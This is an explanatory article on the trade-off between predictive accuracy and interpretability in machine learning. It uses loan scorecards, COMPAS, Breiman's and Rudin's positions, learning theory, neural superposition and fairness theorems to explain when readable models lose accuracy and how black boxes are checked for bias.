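# The trade-off between performance and explainability in machine learning, and how black-box models are monitored for bias

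## What a black-box model is and what is said to be traded

Machine learning fits a predictive model to past examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Some of the resulting models are short enough for a person to read. Others, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are called black boxes because they combine their inputs in so many ways that nobody can follow how they reach an output. Many researchers think black boxes also predict better, so choosing a model that people can understand means accepting lower accuracy. This is called the trade-off between performance and explainability, or between accuracy and interpretability. Other researchers deny that this trade-off exists in general. The dispute matters in practice because banks, hospitals and courts use predictive models in decisions about people, and a model that nobody can read may treat some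 of those people badly without anyone noticing.

### One loan decision

Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower at the time of application (the inputs, or features) and whether the borrower later defaulted (the outcome). An algorithm uses 80,000 of the records, the training data, to adjust a model until its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. The bank holds back the other 20,000 as test data, and the model's error is the share of these that it gets wrong. The test data must be separate because a flexible model can memorise its training data and still predict poorly for new applicants. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, note that "accuracy" in the trade-off debate commonly means accuracy on data the model was not trained on.

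Error alone can mislead when one outcome is rare. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that predicts repayment for everybody has an error of only 10% but is no use to the bank. Most models therefore produce a risk score, and the bank chooses the cut-off above which it refuses a loan. The AUC (area under the curve) measures the quality of the scores regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, while guessing or giving everybody the same score gives 0.5.

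The bank could make its decision with a points system such as this invented one, refusing anyone who reaches four points:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +3 |
| Uses more than 70% of available credit | +2 |
| Less than a year in current job | +1 |
| Oldest account under two years old | +1 |
| Three or more credit applications in six months | +1 |
| Savings cover three months of repayments | −2 |

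An applicant has missed a payment and uses 80% of her credit, and nothing else on the card applies to her. She scores five, and the bank refuses her the loan. With savings, she would have scored three and got it. She can check the sum, and if she never missed a payment, she knows which line to dispute. An algorithm can choose the card's conditions and points from data. *FasterRisk* (2022) includes cards learned this way for predicting loan default.

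A neural network could make the same decision from, say, twenty inputs. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The outputs feed a second layer that does the same, and a final unit turns the result into a probability of default. With two layers of 100 units, the network has 12,301 adjustable numbers. The bank can print them all and a clerk could repeat the arithmetic, but the clerk could not tell the applicant what any one number meant for her, because its effect depends on the others.

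A model with a simple form can still be too large for a person to understand. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) started from a classifier that consists of a single equation. Fitted to 395,492 consumer loans, the equation multiplied 42 features, each raised to its own power. Every part of it was visible, but a loan officer could use little of it. The study then reduced the equation to a scorecard with seven conditions, which flags a loan at eleven points out of seventeen. For example, a loan gets five points if the total interest received is high, five if total payments are low, and two if the last payment was long ago. Several of the conditions depend on facts that exist only after a loan has begun, so the card can pick out loans that are going bad but cannot screen applicants. The card predicted far worse than the equation. However, the study set the cut-offs by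 a simple rule, usually the median, and did not tune them, so the gap does not show how well a carefully built card could predict.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, because it is proprietary, or both, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that the consequences differ. If a complicated model has been published, outsiders at least know which variables it uses and can study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple model that its owner keeps secret.

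The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the model if the company released it. Secrecy still causes problems. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and some may not know this. It also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding the mistake.

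The trade-off concerns only a model's complexity, not its secrecy, because publishing a secret model takes away its owner's commercial advantage without making its predictions worse. Secrecy can still lead to complexity, since a competitor can easily reverse-engineer a very short secret model. As Rudin notes, this gives a company that sells predictions a reason to make its model more complicated than the task requires.

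### Reading, explaining and monitoring

The bank that chooses the network has given up interpretability, meaning that nobody can read the model's own structure. After training, the bank can still produce a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the network's output, perhaps by giving heavy credit use as the main reason for a refusal. That explanation may not match what the network computes. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built on race could reproduce many of the first model's predictions and give a false picture of how it reached them.

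The bank can also use post hoc monitoring. It records who applied, what the network decided and who later defaulted, then measures the results, for instance whether applicants from one district are refused more often than others with similar records. This works however complex the network is, because nobody has to understand its 12,301 numbers, but by itself it does not show why a difference arose. Secrecy is an obstacle for outsiders, who need either the bank's records or permission to submit test cases.

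Much of this monitoring looks for bias. A model used to make decisions about people is biased when it gives one group systematically worse decisions or makes systematically worse errors about them, whether or not anyone intended it. (Statisticians also use the word in a different sense, for an estimate that is consistently too high or too low.) "Worse" can mean more refusals or more mistaken refusals, and the fairness measures that define it precisely can give conflicting results.

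Readable models can be biased too. Lumadjeng and colleagues also derived a card for detecting fraudulent accounts, which gives five points if many accounts share the internet address, two if many share the device, one if the purchase is small and one if the recorded sex has the value 1. It flags an account at eight points. An account that shares both its address and device with many others and made a large purchase has seven points before sex is counted, so the card flags it only if the recorded sex is 1. Sex had almost no weight in the underlying equation, but the method gives at least one point to every condition it keeps. Nobody planned this effect, and it can go unnoticed if nobody checks the card. But anyone who reads the card can find it in a minute, which is the strongest practical argument for models of this kind.

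### How the claim arose

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known early statement of the trade-off in an essay on two cultures in statistics (Breiman, 2001). One culture assumes that a fairly simple formula plus random noise produced the data, and estimates the formula's coefficients. The other treats the mechanism that produced the data as unknown and judges any algorithm by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman sided with the second and thought that statisticians' reliance on the first had kept them from working on interesting problems.

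Breiman saw the value of a readable model in a study of delays in criminal courts. He had grown a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, and explained it to the assembled judges of Colorado. One branch identified District N as slow, and on the way out he heard a judge say that he had known it all along. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, in which perhaps a hundred trees grown with some randomness vote on each case, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On each of ten data sets, the forest made fewer errors than the single tree. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Breiman concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and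 advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. The comparison used trees from one algorithm published in 1984, so it measures only the accuracy lost by using that algorithm. Even with that algorithm, the loss ranged from under a tenth of a percentage point, on a data set where both methods were almost never wrong, to nearly eleven points in reading handwritten digits.

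Fifteen years later, Gunning presented the idea as a chart at a meeting for prospective contractors on a planned explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The chart, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), had prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. It showed deep learning as highly accurate but poorly explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. The slide was labelled "notional", and DARPA did not regard the pattern as fixed, since the programme was to fund techniques that made models more explainable while keeping performance high. A later account of the programme, Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, stated more cautiously that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

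In an article published in its final form in 2019, Rudin criticised the chart because it had no data behind it and no units on either axis. A fair chart would name the algorithms it compared, and comparing a 1984 tree method with a 2018 neural network would prove little about interpretable models as a class. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, which leaves open that there is one in some cases. Where data come as meaningful fields, such as income or number of past offences, Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. A chart of this kind also assumes that the data stay fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than any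 change of algorithm.

In one of the article's examples, a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and number of prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. This is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weak evidence that three rules could match the best complex model, because COMPAS is secret and hand-designed.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "simple" model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests that Breiman meant linear models and the trees of the time. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including trees that modern computers can optimise and additive models that draw a separate curve for each input. Breiman observed that many different models often fit equally well, and Rudin argues from this that some of them should be readable. Rudin limits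 the argument to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and acknowledges that neural networks dominate vision and language.

The older view that there is a trade-off still appears in recent papers. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, treats it as well known that interpretability reduces performance. When readable rules settled 93.5% of its cases, the average cost of wrong decisions was 9.1% higher than with a black box. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the weaker claim that interpretability limits expressivity, the range of patterns a model can fit. A model that can fit more patterns does not necessarily predict new cases better. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the existence of the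 trade-off contentious and cites work on both sides.

According to Grote and Buchholz, a trade-off exists only if we cannot have both goods and neither option is better in every relevant respect. If someone finds a readable model that predicts as well as the best black box, there is no trade-off on that task. Breiman and DARPA claimed that a trade-off usually exists. Rudin denies that it always does and thinks it is rare in high-stakes decisions. Whether a given task involves a trade-off depends on the data, how hard anyone has searched for a good readable model, and what counts as readable.

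### Measuring interpretability

Interpretability, unlike test error, has no agreed definition. Researchers usually count the leaves of a tree, the terms in an equation, or the number of inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls objective measurement "notoriously ambiguous" and compares structure only within a family of models, one kind of tree against another. It mentions an earlier set of criteria that ranked decision trees low, although Breiman gave trees an A+. Counts also don't measure whether the reader understands the inputs. Rossberg and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The explanation is short but useless to anyone who does not know what the bank means by character.

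The counts stand in for some effect on people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested several such effects directly, in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model was presented with either two features or eight, and with its coefficients either visible or hidden. People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were best at working out what it would predict, but they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. On two odd apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was much too high, and people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct it. When the researchers added a note that these apartments were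 unusual, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the visible coefficients had overloaded people's attention. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and trained credit officers might do better. A related experiment, in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), found no evidence that showing fewer features helped people pick out the more accurate model.

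Readers also differ in which form of model they prefer. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed their simplified models to 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers, and asked which form they would want to use in practice. In 57% of cases, the finance group chose a plain sentence listing which inputs should be high or low, and in 29% they chose a points card or simple tally. The AI researchers chose the card or tally in 72% of cases and the sentence in 18%.

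## Why flexible models predict better and are harder to understand

A flexible model can fit more patterns than a simple one. This improves its predictions when the patterns are real, but worsens them when the patterns occur in the training data only by chance. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a model fitted to a sample predicts new cases, separates these two effects.

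### Two sources of error

When a bank chooses a kind of model, it chooses a class, such as all possible points cards with six lines, or all possible settings of a network's 12,301 numbers. The algorithm then uses the training data to pick one member of the class. No class can bring the error down to zero if borrowers with identical records behave differently. Theorists therefore compare a model with the best possible rule, the one that somebody who knew the true probabilities would use. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) divides a model's excess over that rule's error into two parts:

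excess error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the gap between the best possible rule and the best model in the class. More data does not reduce it, because the class cannot express the true pattern. The estimation error is the gap between the best model in the class and the model that the algorithm picked, and it arises because the data do not fully determine the pattern. Suppose the best possible rule misclassifies 10% of borrowers, the best scorecard 14%, and the bank's scorecard 15%. The approximation error is then four percentage points and the estimation error is one.

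Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treated the demand for interpretability as a constraint on this choice. Somebody marks certain members of a class H as readable, and the algorithm may pick only from that subset, H_I. Whatever "readable" means, it follows that

lowest possible error in H ≤ lowest possible error in H_I

The best model in a flexible class is guaranteed to have an error no higher than that of the best readable model only if the flexible class contains all the readable models, because the best readable model is then one of its members. A large enough neural network can match the predictions of any points-based scorecard, so the best such network is at least as accurate as the best scorecard. A forest of a hundred small trees cannot reproduce every weighted sum, so either the best forest or the best weighted sum might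 have the lower error.

The inequality also concerns only the best member of each class, which the algorithm may not find. Suppose that default depends on only one of six yes/no inputs. Borrowers who answer yes to it default with probability 0.7, and the others with probability 0.3. The bank has 64 records, one for each combination of answers. A model that can treat every combination separately has only one record for each, so it predicts whatever that borrower did. It matches its training data perfectly but is right about only 58% of new borrowers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that may use only the relevant input pools 32 records for each answer, so it almost always learns the right rule and reaches about 70% accuracy, the best possible. The more flexible class also contains this rule, so the gap of twelve percentage points is due entirely to estimation error.

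More data closes this gap. Dziugaite and colleagues quote a standard bound that puts the estimation error at most of the order of √(d/m), where m is the number of training records and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the class of models can reproduce every possible pattern of outcomes. The value of d is 21 for weighted sums of 20 yes/no inputs and 1,048,576 for a table with its own prediction for every combination of those inputs. A bank with 80,000 training records has plenty for the weighted sum, but would have no records for more than nine-tenths of the table's cells.

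If the number of records, m, is much larger than the larger class's d, restricting the choice to readable models barely reduces estimation error, and any extra approximation error lowers accuracy. With fewer records, the readable class can be as accurate as the larger one, or more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that studies that report a loss of accuracy and studies that report a gain do not contradict each other. They add that when the larger class contains a model that gets nearly every case right, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to d/m, much faster than √(d/m), and this can outweigh the advantage of the readable class's smaller d.

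This account doesn't fit large neural networks well. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), some networks used in practice learn despite having so many weights that the theory suggests they should be unable to. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) notes that enlarging a network can reduce both kinds of error at once. The bounds cover the worst model that an algorithm might pick from the class, and training often produces a much better one. Limited data is therefore a good reason to prefer a short card to a huge table of combinations, but a weaker reason to prefer the card to a network.

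### Patterns that a sum cannot express

Points cards and additive models can have a large approximation error when the inputs interact. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers earn in dollars and half in euros, and half of each group borrows in each currency. Borrowers default with probability 0.9 if they earn and borrow in different currencies, and 0.1 if the currencies match. (These invented default rates are far too high for real loans.) The best possible rule refuses everyone whose currencies differ, and is right 90% of the time.

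An additive score gives points for the currency of the income and the currency of the loan, and the bank refuses anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. To get all four cases right, both mismatched totals would have to be above the cut-off and both matched totals at or below it. But the two mismatched totals add up to the same number as the two matched totals, because each pair includes each income currency once and each loan currency once. The score can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. For example, a card could give one point for a dollar income and one for a dollar loan, and refuse anyone with at least one point. It would wrongly refuse dollar earners with dollar loans, and its accuracy would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, however much data the bank had.

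Standard methods would not even find this card. Half of dollar earners and half of euro earners default, and the same is true of dollar and euro loans, so neither input predicts default on its own. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit an additive score to a yes/no outcome, would give both a weight near zero. Adding the product of the two inputs as an extra term fixes this. If x₁ is 1 for a dollar income and x₂ is 1 for a dollar loan, the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when the currencies differ and 0 when they match, which gives 90% accuracy. A loan officer who suspected the pattern could add a line to the card for "currencies differ", and a decision tree with four leaves would also work. The approximation error here comes from using sums of separate inputs, and other readable models avoid it.

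Examining inputs in pairs is no longer enough when the outcome depends on three together. In this example, there are three yes/no inputs, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The outcome has probability 0.9 when an odd number of inputs are yes and 0.1 otherwise, a pattern known as parity.

| Terms allowed in the score | Combinations right, out of eight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 6 | 70% |
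| Single inputs and pairs | 7 | 80% |
| Single inputs, pairs and the three-way term | 8 | 90% |

The score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) is 1 if exactly one input is yes, 0 if none or two are, and −3 if all three are. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, it is wrong only when all three are yes. Adding the three-input term 4x₁x₂x₃ corrects this error by raising the score for that case from −3 to 1. An Explainable Boosting Machine adds only a limited number of two-input terms to a sum of curves, so it would stop at 80% on this problem.

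There are too many possible terms to include them all. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations of all sizes. A tree has the same problem, since it needs eight leaves to represent parity with three inputs and 1,024 with ten. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, conclude that the interpretability of additive models comes with lower performance when interactions among many inputs dominate the data.

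A neural network can learn an interaction that nobody specified beforehand, because training adjusts the weights towards whatever combinations of inputs reduce the error. Two hidden units are enough for the currency example. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the final unit adds the two. The sum is 1 if the currencies differ and 0 if they match. A second layer can combine the outputs of the first into interactions among more inputs.

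### Finding the readable model

An accurate, readable model may exist and still be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies if any one of three conditions holds, where each condition is a list of facts that must all be true. People can read such a rule, but in the worst case no algorithm can find an accurate one in a reasonable time, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An algorithm can find an accurate rule quickly if it may instead write it as a long list of requirements, each of which can be met in any of three ways. With 20 inputs, there are up to 64,000 possible requirements, so the result can be hard to read. The long form also needs more data, because the number of records required grows with the cube of the number of inputs, while for the short form it grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

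How much accuracy an interpretable model loses therefore depends on how much approximation error the restriction adds, how much estimation error it removes, and how close the search comes to the best readable model. Theory shows that a loss is possible, but only measurements on real data can show its size for a bank's loans or a hospital's patients. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that theory alone cannot determine how large a class to use, because that depends on what people know about the particular problem. Theorists like parity as an example because sums fail on it so badly, but if loan defaults mostly rise or fall with each input separately, the loss may be close to zero.

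### Why flexible models are opaque

In an additive model, each input has a single effect that a person can plot. When inputs interact, the effect of one depends on the others. In the currency example, having an income in dollars instead of euros raises the probability of default by 0.8 if the loan is in euros and lowers it by 0.8 if the loan is in dollars. The average effect is therefore zero, which is wrong for every borrower. One such interaction is easy to remember, but in a network with 20 yes/no inputs, the effect of each input can vary across all 524,288 combinations of the other 19. Seet and colleagues attribute these entangled interactions directly to the dense connections between a network's units. Large collections of trees are hard to follow for a similar reason, although each tree is readable by itself.

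Networks are also hard to understand because their intermediate quantities often have no names. Each branch of a tree tests something that the bank recorded, such as income, whereas a network's later layers work with quantities that training produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that researchers can identify across different contexts, and stresses that people may have no word for it. A researcher could establish that a network relies on such a concept and still be unable to describe it to a loan officer. Most research looks at concepts that people readily understand, so researchers know little about the others.

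Concepts do not correspond one-to-one with a network's units, or neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single neuron has to represent two unrelated concepts. Suppose each concept occurs in one text in a hundred. The network adds 1 to the neuron's value for the first concept and subtracts 1 for the second, and the next layer treats a positive value as the first concept and a negative value as the second. This fails only when a text contains both concepts, because they cancel and leave the neuron at zero, as if neither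 were present. In 10,000 texts, this happens about once and causes two errors, one for each concept. If the network reserved the neuron for the first concept, it would miss the second about 100 times. Sharing the neuron makes the network more accurate for its size, but it also makes the neuron harder to interpret.

A network can use the same trick to fit three concepts into two neurons, by representing them as directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer can exactly recover any concept that occurs alone, but all three cancel out if they occur at equal strength. Researchers have found this arrangement in small networks that they trained for the purpose. Superposition also makes concepts harder to find. When two concepts share a neuron, the best linear formula for reading off either one accounts for only half of its variation, however rare the concepts are. A researcher who relied on it might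 wrongly conclude that the concept was absent.

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the experiments with small networks show that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Barez and colleagues still treat it as a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of a network with two neurons and two concepts, which could store the sum of the concepts in one neuron and the difference in the other. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Since sharing neurons is useful when there are many concepts and each is rare, superposition is probably more important in models of text and images than in a bank's network with twenty inputs.

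### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Breiman graded models for interpretability by judgement. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a mathematical way to compare them. They called one class of models more interpretable than another if answering certain questions about a model's decision takes less computation in the worst case.

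The questions can be illustrated with the applicant from the first section, who had missed a payment, used 80% of her credit and had no savings. She scored five points, and the bank refuses applicants who score four or more. One question is what smallest change would reverse the decision. For her, changing a single fact is enough, for instance having savings. Another is what smallest set of facts guarantees refusal, whatever else is true of her. That set is the missed payment, the credit use and the lack of savings. A related question is whether a given set of facts is enough to guarantee refusal. The missed payment and the credit use alone are not, because they give five points and savings would bring the total down to three. The last question is how many combinations lead to a particular decision when some facts are fixed. If only the missed payment and the credit use are fixed, 15 of the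 16 combinations of the other four conditions lead to refusal.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts guarantee the decision | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of combinations with a given decision | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

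"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. To find the smallest change for a linear model, a computer only has to rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and reverse the strongest first. For a tree, it can work upwards from the leaves. The other labels are standard grades of difficulty for problems that have no fast method, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

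Networks do worse than trees on every question, and worse than linear models on all but the last. Even on that question, a computer can quickly find a good approximate count for a linear model but not for a network, and it can quickly find the exact count if the linear model's weights are small whole numbers, as on a points card. Trees and linear models each beat the other on one question, so the results do not support rating trees, which Breiman gave an A+, above a good scorecard. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption and for networks with limited numerical precision, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six.

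These results concern the worst case as models grow, and the questions may be easy to answer for a particular network. With 20 yes/no inputs, a computer can run the network on all 1,048,576 combinations, so the bank could answer all four questions about its own network. With several hundred inputs, there are far too many combinations to run. An answer that a computer finds quickly may also not help a person. A tree with a million leaves counts as interpretable by this standard, although nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that the ranking depends on the questions chosen.

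### Simplification and fairness

A simple rule is easier to check for unfairness than a complicated one, but *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that simplifying a rule can make it both less fair and less accurate.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, an institution ranks applicants and admits a fixed share from the top. Each applicant has a true value, such as a chance of success, which depends on her features but not on which of two groups she belongs to. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the more valuable a combination of features is, the smaller that group's share of the applicants who have it. Simplifying a rule means putting applicants with different true values into the same cell and scoring everyone in the cell by its average. Leaving out a feature or using a short decision tree does this. They also assume that different sets of applicants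 never have the same average value by coincidence. They measure a rule's efficiency by the average value of the people it admits, and its equity by the disadvantaged group's share of admissions.

Under these assumptions, they prove that every simplified rule has an alternative that is at least as efficient and as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. Suppose, adapting their examples, that 2,000 people apply to a college, half from each group. Those with strong grades and a strong essay succeed. The others hardly ever do, and their chances fall slightly from one row to the next.

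| Applicants with | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong grades and a strong essay | 720 | 20 |
| Strong grades only | 180 | 80 |
| A strong essay only | 80 | 180 |
| Neither | 20 | 720 |

To keep its rule simple, the college ignores essays and fills 500 places at random from the 1,000 applicants with strong grades. On average, about 74% of the students it admits succeed, and 10% come from the disadvantaged group. It could instead first admit the 20 disadvantaged applicants who have both strengths, then fill the other 480 places at random from the remaining applicants with strong grades. These averages would rise to 74.5% and 11.8%.

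The most accurate rule can admit a smaller share of disadvantaged applicants than the simple rule does. If the college had 740 places and ranked everyone by true value, it would admit the 740 applicants with both strengths. All of them would succeed, but only 2.7% would come from the disadvantaged group, compared with 10% under the simple rule. The superior rule is less accurate than this ranking but improves on the simple rule in both respects. It uses essays only for the disadvantaged group, so it depends on group membership, and using that is illegal in some decisions. A bank that replaces its card with a more accurate black box therefore won't necessarily treat a disadvantaged group better.

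Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that every simplification that ignores group membership creates an incentive to favor the advantaged group. If the college considers both grades and essays, knowing an applicant's group does not help it predict success. If it ignores essays, group membership becomes informative, because 80% of advantaged applicants with strong grades succeed but only 20% of disadvantaged ones do. A college that cared only about success would then fill all 500 places from the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and one interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

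Both theorems need the strict definition of disadvantage, under which one group is disadvantaged at every level of value, not just on average. In a counterexample by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the groups' average values are 0.182 and 0.174, but among applicants with the same value of the more important feature, the group with the lower overall average does better. Adding group membership to the simple rule then improves both efficiency and equity. Anyone applying the theorems to real applicants has to check that the strict definition holds.

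The more general version of the first theorem also applies to many black boxes. It covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives applicants with different true values the same score, equal to their average. A well-calibrated points card does this, and so does a neural network that never sees the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the cost of collecting data and the usual precautions against overfitting also lead to simplification. A black box avoids the problem only if it correctly distinguishes applicants the card treats alike. How often it does so depends on the data, as does the loss of accuracy.

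## How much accuracy interpretable models give up on tabular data

Interpretable models have their best chance of matching black boxes on tabular data, because people already understand what the columns of a loan record or patient file mean. How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up depends on the model and on the black box it is compared with. A weighted sum and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) are both interpretable, but the EBM usually predicts much better. The best black boxes have also improved sharply since most comparisons were published.

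### How an Explainable Boosting Machine works

An EBM is a generalised additive model (GAM), a sum of one curve per input, with a few two-input terms added:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to x_k are the inputs, and the last sum runs over a short list of chosen pairs. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −2.2 means about 10%. In older GAMs, the curves are smooth functions such as splines. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, built the curves from small decision trees instead, and the EBM is the modern version of that method.

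Training starts with every curve flat, so the bank's model predicts the average default rate for everybody. The algorithm takes the first input, such as credit use, and fits a tree with only a few leaves to the model's current errors, using that input alone. If heavy users of credit default more often than the model predicts, the tree raises their score, but the algorithm adds only a small fraction of this correction to the curve, often around one hundredth. It then does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, using the errors that remain. It repeats this cycle up to thousands of times, stopping when the error on held-out records no longer falls.

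The small fraction, called the learning rate, matters because inputs can be correlated. For example, borrowers who miss payments often use a lot of credit too. With full-sized corrections, the model would attribute the entire shared effect to whichever input it fitted first. Many tiny steps that alternate between the inputs divide this effect between the two curves.

The algorithm then holds the curves fixed and tests each pair of inputs. It splits each input at one point, which sorts the records into four groups, and measures how much the error would fall if it corrected each group separately. In the earlier example of loans in dollars and euros, both curves stay flat, but this test finds the pair. The algorithm keeps the most useful pairs and trains a small two-way table for each, again in tiny steps.

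After training, all the trees for credit use add up to one curve, so the bank can plot the curve and discard the trees. Suppose the constant is −2.2, an applicant's missed payment adds 1.1, her credit use adds 0.9, their combination adds another 0.3, and everything else adds nothing. Her score is 0.1, which means a default probability of about 52%. She can see from the curve how far she would have to reduce her credit use to fall below the bank's cut-off. However, a model with fifty inputs has fifty such curves plus its two-way tables, so an EBM takes far longer to read than a points card.

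### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a readable rule-based model trained on the same data included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

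Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The network had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected for asthma, but it did not know what similar patterns the network contained, so it chose logistic regression and gave up the extra accuracy.

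Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions to pneumonia records. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, so the interpretable model gave up no accuracy to the random forest on these data. The asthma effect again appeared as a visible term, as did similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could delete or redraw such terms.

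Test data would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had received the same intensive care. Correcting the asthma term could have lowered the measured AUC while making the model safer. A hospital could also have found the pattern in the neural network by changing the asthma entry and watching the output, but only if somebody had thought to try it. With the readable model, doctors can see every term, although they still have to recognise which ones are dangerous.

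### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Breiman named his observation about equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Later work turned the observation into an argument against the trade-off. If F is a class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set for a margin ε is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

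If the bank's best possible model has an error of 12% and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of at most 13%. If any of these models is simple, the bank can use it and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose a model would be wrong about a share e of borrowers if their circumstances fully determined whether they repaid, but chance events then reverse the outcome for a share ρ of them, whatever their circumstances. The model is now wrong when it was wrong before and the outcome did not flip, or when it was right and the outcome flipped:

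new error = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

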